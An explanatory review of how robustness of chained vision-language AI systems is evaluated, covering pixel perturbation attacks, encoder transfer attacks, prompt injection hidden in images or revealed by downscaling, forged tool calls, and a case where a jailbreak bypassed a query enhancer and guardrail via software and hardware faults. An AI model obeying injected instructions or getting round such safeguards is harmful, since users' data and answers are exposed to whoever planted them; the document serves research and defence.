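# Robustness evaluation of AI systems that chain vision models with language models

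## The systems and the robustness test they inherit

A general-purpose AI system that handles images usually contains more than one model. One network turns the picture into numbers, another may locate objects in it, and a language model takes the results, plans the next step and writes the reply. Robustness evaluation measures how well such a system keeps working when its inputs get worse, whether from accidents such as camera shake or from deliberate changes to the image. Researchers developed the standard methods on a simpler system, the image classifier, which is a single network that takes one picture and returns one label. In a chained system, the output of one component (a model or program) becomes the input of another.

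Suppose a site manager uploads a photo and asks, "How many people in this photo wear helmets?" The language model plans to find the people, check each head and count those wearing helmets. It writes a request for a detector, a network that locates objects. A small program called a parser reads the request and starts the detector, which returns a list of boxes, one per person, each given by four coordinates. Another program crops the photo to each box, a classifier labels every crop "helmet" or "no helmet", and the language model turns the labels into the answer "Four." The manager sees only that answer, although five components have handled the data in several forms.

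### Three ways to connect vision and language

In 2022 and early 2023, the language models that most developers could use took only text, so researchers connected them to separate vision tools. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) built VisProg around GPT-3, a text-only language model from OpenAI. After seeing a few instructions paired with short programs, GPT-3 wrote a program for each new instruction. Each line of the program names a module, its inputs and a variable to hold its output. VisProg had 20 modules, including an object detector, a question-answering model, a cropping function and a counter. One of its test questions, similar to the site manager's, was whether a small truck is to the left or the right of the people wearing helmets. VisProg locates the people, crops the region on one side of them, and asks the question-answering model whether that crop contains a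 small truck. On a set of such multi-step questions, it scored 2.7 points higher than the question-answering model alone.

GPT-3 writes the whole VisProg program before any component has processed the image. If the detector then misses a worker, the program stays the same and the count is one too low. VisProg does save every intermediate box and crop, and its designers used this record for error analysis. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) takes a similar approach with ordinary Python. A code-generating model writes a script that calls vision modules, and the computer runs it.

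Two other systems from March 2023 put the language model in a loop, so that it reads each tool result before choosing the next call. *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) links a language model to 22 vision models through a "prompt manager", a program that converts everything visual into text. The language model receives a file name instead of the image, and each new file name records which operation produced the file and which earlier file it came from. Because a model that can't see an image can easily make up its contents, the system's prompts include instructions to stick to the tools' output and not to invent image content or file names.

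*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also passes the image as a file path. To call a tool, ChatGPT writes a sentence that begins with "Assistant," and a text-matching rule extracts the tool's name and the path. A detector returns each box as a string with the object's name and four coordinates, so the language model would answer the helmet question by reasoning over text alone. The paper lists this conversion into words as a limitation. It also reports that the system was hard to evaluate with concrete accuracy figures because suitable benchmarks did not exist.

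A vision-language model, or VLM, works without the tools by joining a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers called vectors, to a language model that takes those vectors alongside the words of the question. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. In LLaVA, an open VLM that researchers often test, a small projection layer converts CLIP's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision has a larger encoder and feeds the visual vectors into the language model through extra layers inserted at intervals. Both models answer a question about helmets directly, without producing boxes or labels that a person could check. The design is convenient for testers because every operation between the pixels and the answer is smooth, so they can calculate how a tiny change in any pixel would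 shift the answer.

The systems of 2025 and 2026 combine the two approaches. A VLM receives the image directly and can also crop, enlarge or draw on it, then take in the result as a new image. In *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) sort these systems by whether the model gets the new image by calling a fixed tool, writing its own code or generating the image internally. They add that a capable model will mix these methods, and that a simple measuring tool often works better than an elaborate simulation. For the helmet question, such a model might answer at once for the three workers in front, then zoom in on a blurred figure by the crane. The number of times it looks depends on what it has already found.

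Agents that operate a computer from screenshots extend the loop. The model receives an image of the screen and outputs an action, such as a click at a given position or typed text. A program carries out the action, and the model receives a new screenshot. An agent with the site manager's task might open a folder of photos, enlarge the right one, count, and enter "4" in a safety form. The answer is then stored in a database, and an earlier misplaced click could have put it in the wrong row.

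### The test for a single classifier

The inherited test starts with clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. The tester then states a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the most widely used guide to this kind of testing, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's full internals, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. Capability usually means a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change the image.

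For images, the budget is usually a cap on the change to any single pixel value, written ε (epsilon). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight steps, a change that people rarely notice. The cap is meant to keep the correct answer the same. A photo of four helmets still shows four helmets after every pixel has moved by eight steps. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such limits. They defend the convention on the grounds that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, although passing the test does not guarantee that it will withstand them.

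Robust accuracy is the share of test items that the classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation within the budget. For a classifier f and n test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$
\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]
$$

Here δ is the change to the image, the condition under "min" keeps every pixel change within ε, and the bracket equals 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is wrong. An image counts as lost if even one allowed perturbation makes the label wrong. If a classifier labels 450 of 500 photos correctly and an attacker can break 300 of those 450, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 30%. The two are equal at a budget of zero. As the budget grows, robust accuracy can only stay level or fall, because every perturbation allowed under a small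 budget is also allowed under a larger one.

Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers search for bad ones, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack available to someone who relies on gradients. The search starts at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that would make the output more wrong. Every pixel then moves a small step α in that direction, and any pixel that has strayed further than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name:

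$$
x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)
$$

In this formula $x^t$ is the image after t steps, L the loss, θ the model's parameters, and Π the projection. The search repeats the step many times, often from several starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so further restarts would probably not have found a much higher loss.

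PGD can miss perturbations, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the true value. Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide because weak searches had repeatedly made vulnerable published defences look robust. They recommend some quick checks. Doubling the number of search steps should not lower accuracy further, and a larger perturbation budget should never raise it. Once the budget passes half the pixel range, accuracy should drop to the level of guessing, because an attacker can then turn any picture solid grey.

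Blur, noise, fog and heavy compression have no intent behind them, so testers don't search for the worst case. They apply a fixed set of such changes at several strengths and average the accuracy over all of them. This average estimates how often the system fails in bad conditions, while worst-case accuracy estimates whether somebody can make it fail. Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, 2025) reserves "robustness" for ordinary degradation such as compression and rotation and uses "security" for attacks. Most of the adversarial literature calls both robustness, though "robust accuracy" always refers to accuracy under attack.

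The formula depends on facts about classifiers that hardly needed stating when only classifiers were being tested. The tester controls the whole input, which is a single image. Each image has one correct label, so deciding whether an answer is wrong takes no judgement. One distance measure sets the budget. The system is a single model, and the tester can compute gradients from its output back to the pixels. The test takes one step and ends when the model outputs a label.

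The helmet chain fits none of these well. Its language model works from a photo, a question and a series of tool results. Its final answer may be right by luck, when missing one worker and wrongly detecting a hard hat on a bucket cancel out. There is no obvious way to measure how far one list of boxes is from another. The parser either recognises a tool's name or doesn't, so gradients can't pass through it. For components without useful gradients, Carlini and colleagues suggest running the component as it is but treating its output as equal to its input when calculating gradients. That works for a filter that cleans up an image slightly. A parser or a detector produces a different kind of output from its input, so the approximation has little basis. Some attacks need no gradients, but they can take more than 100,000 queries per image, and in a chain each query runs every component.

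### The test applied to a vision-language model

The test fits VLMs better than it fits the other designs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, December 2025) applied it almost unchanged to LLaVA-1.5-13B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. Both are old models by late 2026, but a white-box test needs the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems. The models were tested on 500 items from VQA v2, a public visual question answering dataset in which each item has an image, a question and a list of answers that people had given. The attacker knew everything about the model, could change only the image, and aimed to make the answer worse in any way rather than to produce a particular one. Fox and colleagues ran PGD at six budgets, with 5 steps at the smallest and 30 at the largest.

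| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B, accuracy (%) | Llama 3.2 Vision, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 4/255 | about 80 | 32.4 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Fox and colleagues conclude that both models are vulnerable but that Llama 3.2 Vision appears more robust, since it lost about 10 points at the largest budget while LLaVA lost 36. They suggest the reason may be Llama's more elaborate connection between vision and language or its much larger training set.

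The first conclusion is safe, but the second is doubtful because the figures fail the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Llama's accuracy rises from 32.4% to 37.4% as the budget grows from 4/255 to 128/255, which cannot happen if the search is finding the worst case. At 128/255 an attacker could turn every photo solid grey, yet LLaVA still answered 67.4% of questions correctly. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, since many of the questions are yes-or-no, and a run on plain grey images would show how much. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture entirely, and LLaVA still scored above 50%. The reported scores are therefore upper limits on accuracy under the strongest attack, and probably loose ones. Llama's clean score is also low, at 42.8% against the 75.2% that Meta reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to their own set-up,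 such as prompt format or image preparation. The ranking by points lost also depends on the budget. At 8/255 LLaVA lost 8.4 points from its clean score of 87.4% and Llama lost 9.8, but at 128/255 LLaVA lost 20.0 and Llama only 5.4.

LLaVA looks much less robust under a stronger search. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested the smaller 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 500 images from the same dataset. They used an automatically tuned version of PGD with 100 steps, aimed at an answer known to be correct. Accuracy fell from 75.46% on clean images to 28.40% at 4/255 and 26.34% at 8/255. Accuracy at 8/255 dropped to zero when they attacked again with several correct answers as targets and reran the surviving images at higher numerical precision. The models differ in size, and the two teams may have scored answers differently,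 so the results are not directly comparable. But the gap between 79% and zero at the same budget is far too wide for those differences to explain, so most of it must come from the quality of the search.

Fox and colleagues keep most of the classifier's assumptions. They hold the question fixed and change only the image, under the same pixel cap. Gradients run through the whole VLM, and no further step follows the answer. They drop the assumption of a single correct label because people phrase answers differently. Instead, they count an answer as correct if it matches any one of the human answers, or if either string contains the other. This rule allows for harmless differences such as "helmet" and "a helmet", but it would also accept "4" for a photo in which people had counted 14.

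## Where an error or an attacker can enter the chain

The classifier test has a single entry point, the image. In the helmet chain, different people may control the photo, the manager's question and each tool result. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys threats to compound AI systems, its term for products that combine several models with databases and ordinary software. It lists the parties involved in such a system, including the hardware maker, the cloud company, the owners of the models and training data, the developers of third-party software and the person who supplies the input. A threat model for a chain therefore has to state which component the attacker can reach, as well as what the attacker wants and knows.

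### The photo before a model receives it

The classifier test examines only one entry point, the pixels, and checks only for wrong labels. A VLM writes free text, so an attacker can aim for a particular sentence. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) changed a model's captions by altering pixel values by at most 1/255 of their range. They pointed out that the victim may be an honest user, because whoever publishes the picture can make that user's assistant direct them to a malicious website or give them false news. The site manager could be such a victim if a subcontractor supplied the photo.

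The photo may also contain words. A poster in the background can at most push a classifier to a wrong label, but a language model may treat the poster's text as a request. In this attack, called prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in content that the system reads, and the system follows them as if the user had given them. Anyone who can put up a sign or edit a screenshot can try it. The pixel cap does not cover this attack, because printed letters change a small part of the image by nearly the full range from white to black. Of the 65 attack studies surveyed in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 14 mainly tried to take over a model's behaviour and 20 mainly tried to corrupt its answers.

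Most systems shrink a large photo before the model receives it. Classifier tests usually perturb images that are already the right size for the network, so they don't test the resizer. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes images whose hidden instructions become legible only after shrinking. The company's researchers used these images to extract user data from products including Google's Gemini CLI.

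Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, measured how often a hidden instruction becomes readable to a model only after the picture is shrunk. They generated 300 pictures with an instruction woven into a busy texture such as foliage. An attempt counted as a success if the model could not recover the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but could at 64 by 64. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75%. It fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336, the size that LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes. When web agents encountered the same pictures on a page, about 4% of cases ended in compromised behaviour. Every picture started at 512 pixels, so the results cannot separate the effect of a small final image from the effect of an eightfold reduction. The two can differ in practice, since a phone photo 4,000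 pixels wide may be reduced eightfold and still be 500 pixels wide.

Resizing can also remove the evidence that the answer depends on. For example, if a resizer averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, raising one by 40 and lowering the other by 40 changes the photo but not the average. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the resizers in real VLMs, which use more complicated weights. It constructs pairs of images that have opposite correct answers to the same question but reach the model as bit-for-bit identical data. The method produced such pairs for 17 of 20 preprocessing configurations, and the paper proves that it cannot for the other three. No model can average more than 50% accuracy on such a pair. Robust accuracy does not capture this failure because it counts changes in the model's answer and is calculated as if the correct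 answer stays fixed, whereas here only the correct answer changes.

### The vision encoder that many products share

Developers usually build a detector, a captioner or a VLM on a public vision encoder, often a version of CLIP, rather than train one from scratch. An attacker can download the same encoder, search for a perturbation on their own computer, and send the altered image to a product they have never queried. The attacker only has to push the encoder's vectors for the altered image away from its vectors for the original, which does not require knowing the correct answer.

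Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, tested how well such perturbations transfer to other models. They computed the perturbations using only CLIP encoders, with a budget of 8/255, by turning each image patch's vector away from its original direction at every layer. They then ran more than 20 models on the perturbed images, covering four tasks: segmentation (labelling every pixel), object detection, captioning and visual question answering. One segmentation model's score fell from 54.07 to 6.13, and LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell from 54.1% to 37.6%.

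Under perturbation, the question-answering models kept an average of 67% of their clean score, while the detectors kept 29% on the object classes they had trained on and 14% on new ones. A chain that relies on a detector may therefore lose more performance than a VLM does on the same photo. Hu and colleagues suggest that question-answering models often guess from the wording of the question, in which case part of the 67% didn't depend on the picture.

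The models also tended to make the same mistake. On one photo, most of them reported a person who was not there. In the helmet chain, the detector and a checking model could both report a worker who does not exist. Attacks built with encoders that had the same architecture but had learned only to classify images were much weaker, so the shared weakness seems to come from CLIP's training on images and captions together. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that universal perturbations, where one fixed change works on many different images, transfer across datasets, models and tasks.

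By August 2026, the attack took little compute. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tests it on four small open VLMs, in which the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. For one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, computing a perturbation through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while a search through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

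The untargeted attack only had to make the model's description stop matching the original picture, and at least 93% of attempts succeeded on every model at the smallest budget. The targeted attack had to make the model describe a second picture chosen at random, and its success rate ranged from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision. The smallest budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255, which is larger than the usual 8/255. A separate language model judged whether two descriptions matched, and a run with random noise of the same size would show how many mismatches were not caused by the attack.

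Zini and colleagues assumed that the attacker had access to the encoder of the model under attack, and left transfer between architectures to future work. But models in the same family often share an encoder. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version they tested, so an attacker could prepare images for the larger model on modest hardware.

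Attacks transfer less well when the encoders differ. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe two conditions for success. The perturbation must disturb the target's own encoder, and the disturbance must then survive the language model and change the answer. They compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to different models. The overlap between a CLIP encoder and LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder of the same type, was 0.112 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Two random selections would score about 0.11. A perturbation concentrated on the patches one encoder relies on can easily miss those that matter to another system.

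Hu and colleagues spread the change over the whole image, which may be why it transferred as well as it did. Still, LLaVA's accuracy fell only to 50.2% when they computed the change on a CLIP encoder with a very different design from LLaVA's own. Zhang and colleagues got better transfer, including to commercial models, by using a caption to choose which regions to disturb. A tester who attacks a closed product with one unrelated encoder and gets a low success rate has learned little about its robustness.

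Developers can replace the fragile encoder with one trained on attacked images. Malik and colleagues compared several inside LLaVA, using their strongest attack at 8/255. FARE retrains CLIP but keeps its vectors close to the old ones, so developers can swap in the new encoder without changing the language model. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained from the start on attacked images paired with captions from the web. The caption scores below measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

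| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The best encoder recovers a lot of performance under attack, but it still keeps only about 61% of its clean accuracy on questions and 47% of its clean caption score. The encoder has to be made robust before the model is trained on attacked images. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images with the standard CLIP encoder, its clean caption score dropped from 100.3 to 54.8 and its scores under attack were zero. The robust encoders are also worse at reading text in images. Clean accuracy on questions about such text was 42.9%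 with standard CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 31.0% with FARE.

A robust encoder protects against small pixel changes but probably does little about the other entry points. For example, if a poster in the photo contains an instruction, an encoder that represents the words accurately passes the instruction on to the language model.

### Tool results, tool calls and checkers

Unlike a classifier, the language model in the helmet chain has several intermediate inputs, and it usually cannot tell whether a list of boxes came from a working detector, a broken one or somebody who tampered with the reply. The tool's developer controls this channel, and anyone whose content the tool processes also controls it indirectly. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker may have influenced the user's prompt, a retrieved page or the output of another tool, and therefore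 treats every value that a language model passes to a tool as potentially hostile.

The text format of tool calls is another weak point. The parser acts on any correctly written request, whatever its source. Ananto and colleagues got attacker-written calls to run on all six agent frameworks they tried, because the software checked a call's form but not its origin. They then tested 3,405 tools on 273 servers and confirmed security bugs in 343 tools on 118 of the servers. Typically, a tool meant to open files in one folder accepts a path to a file elsewhere and returns normally, so a test that only looks for crashes would miss the bug. Even without an attacker, the parser can cause a failure by dropping a sensible request over a small formatting error.

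Designers often add a model that checks the work. If the checker receives the same shrunken photo, it misses the same details. In experiments by Cakiroglu and colleagues, a checking model gave identical scores to both images in all 18 matched pairs that they scored, and different scores in all 18 control pairs. They prove that longer reasoning, or a second look at the same data, cannot help in such a case. Only new information from the image can help, such as a sharper crop of the original. A checker built on the same encoder as the main model may also fail on the same perturbation, and an attacker can target the checker directly.

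### Changing the image and the question together

Fox and colleagues changed only the image. In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) searched for a small change to the image and a rewording of the question at the same time. They ran the search on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker controls, then tried the results on other models, using 1,000 sampled items that every target model had answered correctly. The table shows attack success rates, the share of items on which the answer changed. For attacks that change only one input, it gives the best result among those they compared.

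| Model and task | Image only (%) | Question only (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, question answering | 25.0 | 21.0 | 91.0 |
| ViLT, question answering | 65.2 | 17.2 | 94.3 |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 27.2 | 33.8 | 58.5 |
| ViLT, visual reasoning | 52.2 | 32.2 | 73.3 |

In the first row, a tester who ran the two single-input attacks separately would find at most 46% of the items vulnerable, and that many only if no item fell to both. The joint attack broke 91%. A made-up example shows why. Suppose the model prefers "four" to "three" by a margin of 10, and changing the photo and rewording the question each cut that margin by 6. Either change alone leaves "four" ahead, but both together produce "three".

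The table overstates how much of the gain comes from coordination. On visual reasoning, the joint attack broke fewer items than the two single attacks added together, so that result doesn't require any interaction between the image and text changes. The single-input attacks were also other teams' methods, and a fairer comparison would run the new search with either its image or text half switched off. An older joint attack, Co-Attack, reached only 14.2% on BLIP question answering, worse than the best image-only method. Ramesh Babu and colleagues penalised rewordings that strayed from the original meaning but did not forbid them, so some of the new questions may have had a different correct answer. Even so, the gap between 46% and 91% is too large for a tester to assume that testing each input separately is enough.

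### The number of threat models

Each channel is either under the attacker's control or not. With n channels there are 2ⁿ combinations, and leaving out the one in which the attacker controls nothing gives

$$
2^{n}-1
$$

Suppose the helmet system has five channels: the photo, the question, a web page with site rules, the detector's reply and the checker's verdict. The attacker may control one of them (5 ways), two (10), three (10), four (5) or all five (1), which makes 31 threat models. A 100-step search on each of 500 photos takes 50,000 runs of the whole chain for one threat model and 1.55 million for all 31. Adding a second attacker goal doubles the total.

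Testers can reduce the number of channel combinations they test. Channels controlled by the same person can count as one, such as the pixels of a photo and any words in it, which are both controlled by whoever supplies the photo. Other combinations are unlikely, since a stranger who posts pictures online rarely also controls the detector. An attacker can always leave a channel unused, so a strong enough search should never do worse when it gains a channel. If the system withstands the largest realistic combination, the smaller ones inside it need no separate test. If it fails, which is more likely, the tester has to work through the smaller combinations to find out which channel caused the failure.

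Published research covers the combinations unevenly. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video. Their survey leaves out systems without a language model at the core. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers and sorts them into seven layers, from the underlying model to tools and governance, but excludes classical attacks on vision models. Both surveys largely leave out attacks that perturb a photo to fool a separate detector and so mislead a text-only planner.

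### When a longer chain blocks the attack

Extra components can also hinder an attacker. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes query enhancers, models that rewrite the user's input before the main model receives it. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, depend on exact wording, so paraphrasing breaks them. A query enhancer rewrites every input, hostile or not, so it can break these attacks without detecting them. It therefore avoids the limit Chu describes, that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

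Random noise can offer similar protection for images. When Malik and colleagues added noise to each picture before LLaVA processed it, scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust encoders, with little loss on clean images. The attacks depended on a fragile arrangement of pixels, which the noise disrupted, moving the images' vectors back towards those of the originals. The defence worked against an attacker who knew about the noise and planned for it, but not against a fully informed attacker who adapted to it.

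A vulnerable component does not prove that the whole chain is vulnerable, so a tester has to run the attack through the complete system to find out. A component that blocks the attack does not prove that the system is safe either, because it protects the system only while every input passes through it. Banerjee and colleagues showed this on a pipeline with a query enhancer in front of the language model and a guardrail, a second model that screens for unsafe content. They used an ordinary software flaw to skip the enhancer and a hardware fault to get past the guardrail, and the jailbreak reached the language model with its wording unchanged.

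## What happens when a vision tool returns a wrong result

Even without an attacker, a detector can miss a worker who is half hidden behind a pillar or standing in deep shadow. It then returns a list that is one box short, with no sign that anything is missing. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for such cases, in which a tool returns an incorrect result and nothing detects it. A timeout or a malformed reply is easier to handle because it signals the software running the chain to try again.

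### How errors add up along a chain

The simplest estimate multiplies the success rates of the steps. If a chain has n steps, the task needs all of them, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, then

$$
P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}
$$

If a chain has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each step to succeed about 99% of the time. The number of steps is easy to underestimate. A system that checks for helmets in a photo of eight workers needs 16 steps, because it has to find each worker and then classify each head. At 95% per step, it gets all 16 right only 44% of the time.

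Errors in real chains are seldom independent. A dark photo tends to make the detector and the classifier fail together, which concentrates the failures in fewer tasks. Suppose a task needs ten steps and each step fails on 5% of tasks. If all ten steps fail on the same tasks, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If no two steps fail on the same task, it succeeds only 50% of the time. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the chain's success rate if each rate is conditional, meaning it is measured on the cases where every earlier step succeeded. Testing each component separately doesn't measure those conditional rates.

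The estimate also treats every error as final. Let s be the probability that a tool's result is correct. After a correct result the rest of the chain reaches the right answer at rate a, and after a wrong result it does so at rate r. Then

$$
P(\text{right answer}) = s\,a + (1-s)\,r
$$

Multiplying the success rates assumes that r, the system's accuracy when the tool is wrong, is zero. Later steps can raise r above zero by masking or repairing the error. An error is masked when, for example, a manager asks only whether anyone is without a helmet and the detector misses one of three bareheaded workers. It is repaired if a later step zooms in and finds the missed worker. Errors can also be amplified, in which case r falls below the score the system would have reached without the tool.

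Some robot experiments have measured recovery from failures. *VoLo* (2026) describes a robot agent in which a VLM plans, calls tools and monitors progress. At least one physical failure, such as picking up the wrong object, occurred in 70 of 90 episodes, and the agent recovered in 38 of those 70. In *NovaPlan*, Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested a robot system that generates short videos of a possible next move, picks a feasible one and converts it into arm motion. It completed 23 of 30 trials when it could attempt a correction after a failed move, and 15 of 30 when the trial ended at the first failure.

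VLMs can repair silent failures too. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLM nine tools, including a detector, a zoom function and a program writer, and stores each result for later steps. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had to count the pills in a photo of 139. A search for "pill" returned 134 objects and a search for "round pill" returned 72, most of them duplicates. The model requested a program to merge the two lists, and the program returned a total of zero without an error message. The model rejected that total as impossible, requested a new program and reached 139. Without tools it had answered 137. Zhou and colleagues picked the example by hand, so it shows that such repairs happen but not how often.

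Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, tested an agent built on the VLM Qwen3-VL-30B, with tools for reading text, detecting objects, outlining them, cropping and estimating depth. They made the model choose one of the answer options immediately before and after each tool call. In 309 sampled calls, the tool's output was wrong and the model's answer before the call was right. The answer became wrong after 43 of those calls, or 13.9%. Another VLM judged which outputs were wrong, and two runs of that judge disagreed on 35% of the sampled calls, so the true rate could be quite different. Even so, most of the wrong outputs did not immediately change the answer. Over all 15,782 calls, including those with correct outputs, 78.3% left the model's choice unchanged, 11.8% changed a wrong choice to a right one, and 9.9% changed a right choice to a wrong one.

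Some designs include a repair step. *In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) describes a robot controller that locates objects with a detector and passes the job to a VLM when the detector is uncertain or fails. This helps only when the detector's uncertainty is visible, so a confident box around the wrong object goes uncorrected.

Masked errors can mislead anyone who judges a system by its final answers. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write programs that call vision tools. They ran each program, kept those that gave the right answer, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. Accuracy rose and then fell, because some programs had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and the training reinforced it. Adding a small set of programs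 corrected by hand made the training more stable. A tester who counts only final answers makes the same mistake as this training method, since a program that was right by luck on one photo may fail on the next.

### Two robust components can make a fragile pair

Detector tests commonly score a box by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. A score of 0.5 or more counts as correct, and Gupta and Kembhavi used this threshold when they tested VisProg on tagging objects. A box drawn around only the lower half of a worker scores exactly 0.5, so the detector passes even though the crop it sends to the helmet classifier contains no head. The classifier may also have passed its own test, on crops of whole people with noise and blur added. That test didn't include crops without heads, so the label it returns for this one is not evidence of whether the worker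 is wearing a helmet.

The handover between the two components therefore needs a condition of its own. Let A be the first component and B the second. Let $S_B(x)$ be the set of inputs derived from photo x on which testers have shown that B works. The test of B carries over to the pair only if

$$
A(x+\delta) \in S_B(x) \quad \text{for every permitted change } \delta
$$

For any change to the photo within the agreed limits, the first component's output must stay inside the range on which the second was tested. That range is easy to state for pixels, for example all images within 8/255 of the original. For boxes, a tester could set a tolerance for each edge, but published tests rarely do, and no edge tolerance covers a missing box. The range is even harder to define for captions. "A man in a hard hat beside a crane" and "a construction worker on a site" could both pass as good captions of the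 same picture, but only the first mentions the hard hat, and a text-only language model has no access to the picture.

The same condition also applies when the language model sends a request to a tool. Khan and colleagues point out that developers often don't know exactly what a vision model can and can't do. A detector may find a "white mug" easily but do poorly on a "microwaveable mug", and a question-answering model may answer "is the car blue?" correctly but fail on "is the car not blue?". Before training, their language model sent a detector the request "meat in a box", which was too complicated for the detector. A call can therefore fail even when the request is sensible and the detector has an excellent test score.

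The form of a tool's result matters as well as its accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B raw access to their tools, its average score rose from 37.1 to 40.8, but its score on general questions about images fell from 58.0 to 52.4. After they added fuller tool descriptions and converted the outputs into labelled pictures and short summaries, the average rose to 44.2 and the score on general questions partly recovered to 56.1. They made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

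A tester can build a test set for the classifier by running the detector on many degraded photos and saving the boxes it returns, without formally defining the range of detector errors. This set samples only the errors that particular detector is likely to make, so the tester has to collect a new one whenever somebody replaces the detector.

### Tracing a failure to one component

When a chain gives a wrong answer, developers want to know which component to fix. Gupta and Kembhavi used VisProg's saved boxes, crops and programs to trace each error to a source, in about 100 outputs on each of four tasks. On multi-step questions about a single image, the largest source was the program written by GPT-3, which was wrong in 16% of the samples. On statements about pairs of images, it was the question-answering model, and they estimated that a better one could improve performance by up to 24%. In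 tagging, it was the module that lists candidate names, and in image editing, it was the module that selects a region. With about 100 samples, a measured share of 16% is compatible with a true share of roughly 10% to 24%, so this method can identify the largest source of error but can't rank the smaller ones.

Zhou and colleagues did the same job at a much larger scale by using a model to inspect the failures. They took 9,893 failed runs of Qwen3-VL-8B on 22 benchmarks and gave each to Kimi K3, a VLM from Moonshot. Kimi K3 received the question, the correct answer, every tool call and the images. It judged whether each tool result was useful and correct, then chose the main cause of the failure from a list of six. On a random sample of 100 failures, its labels matched human annotators' labels 92% of the time.

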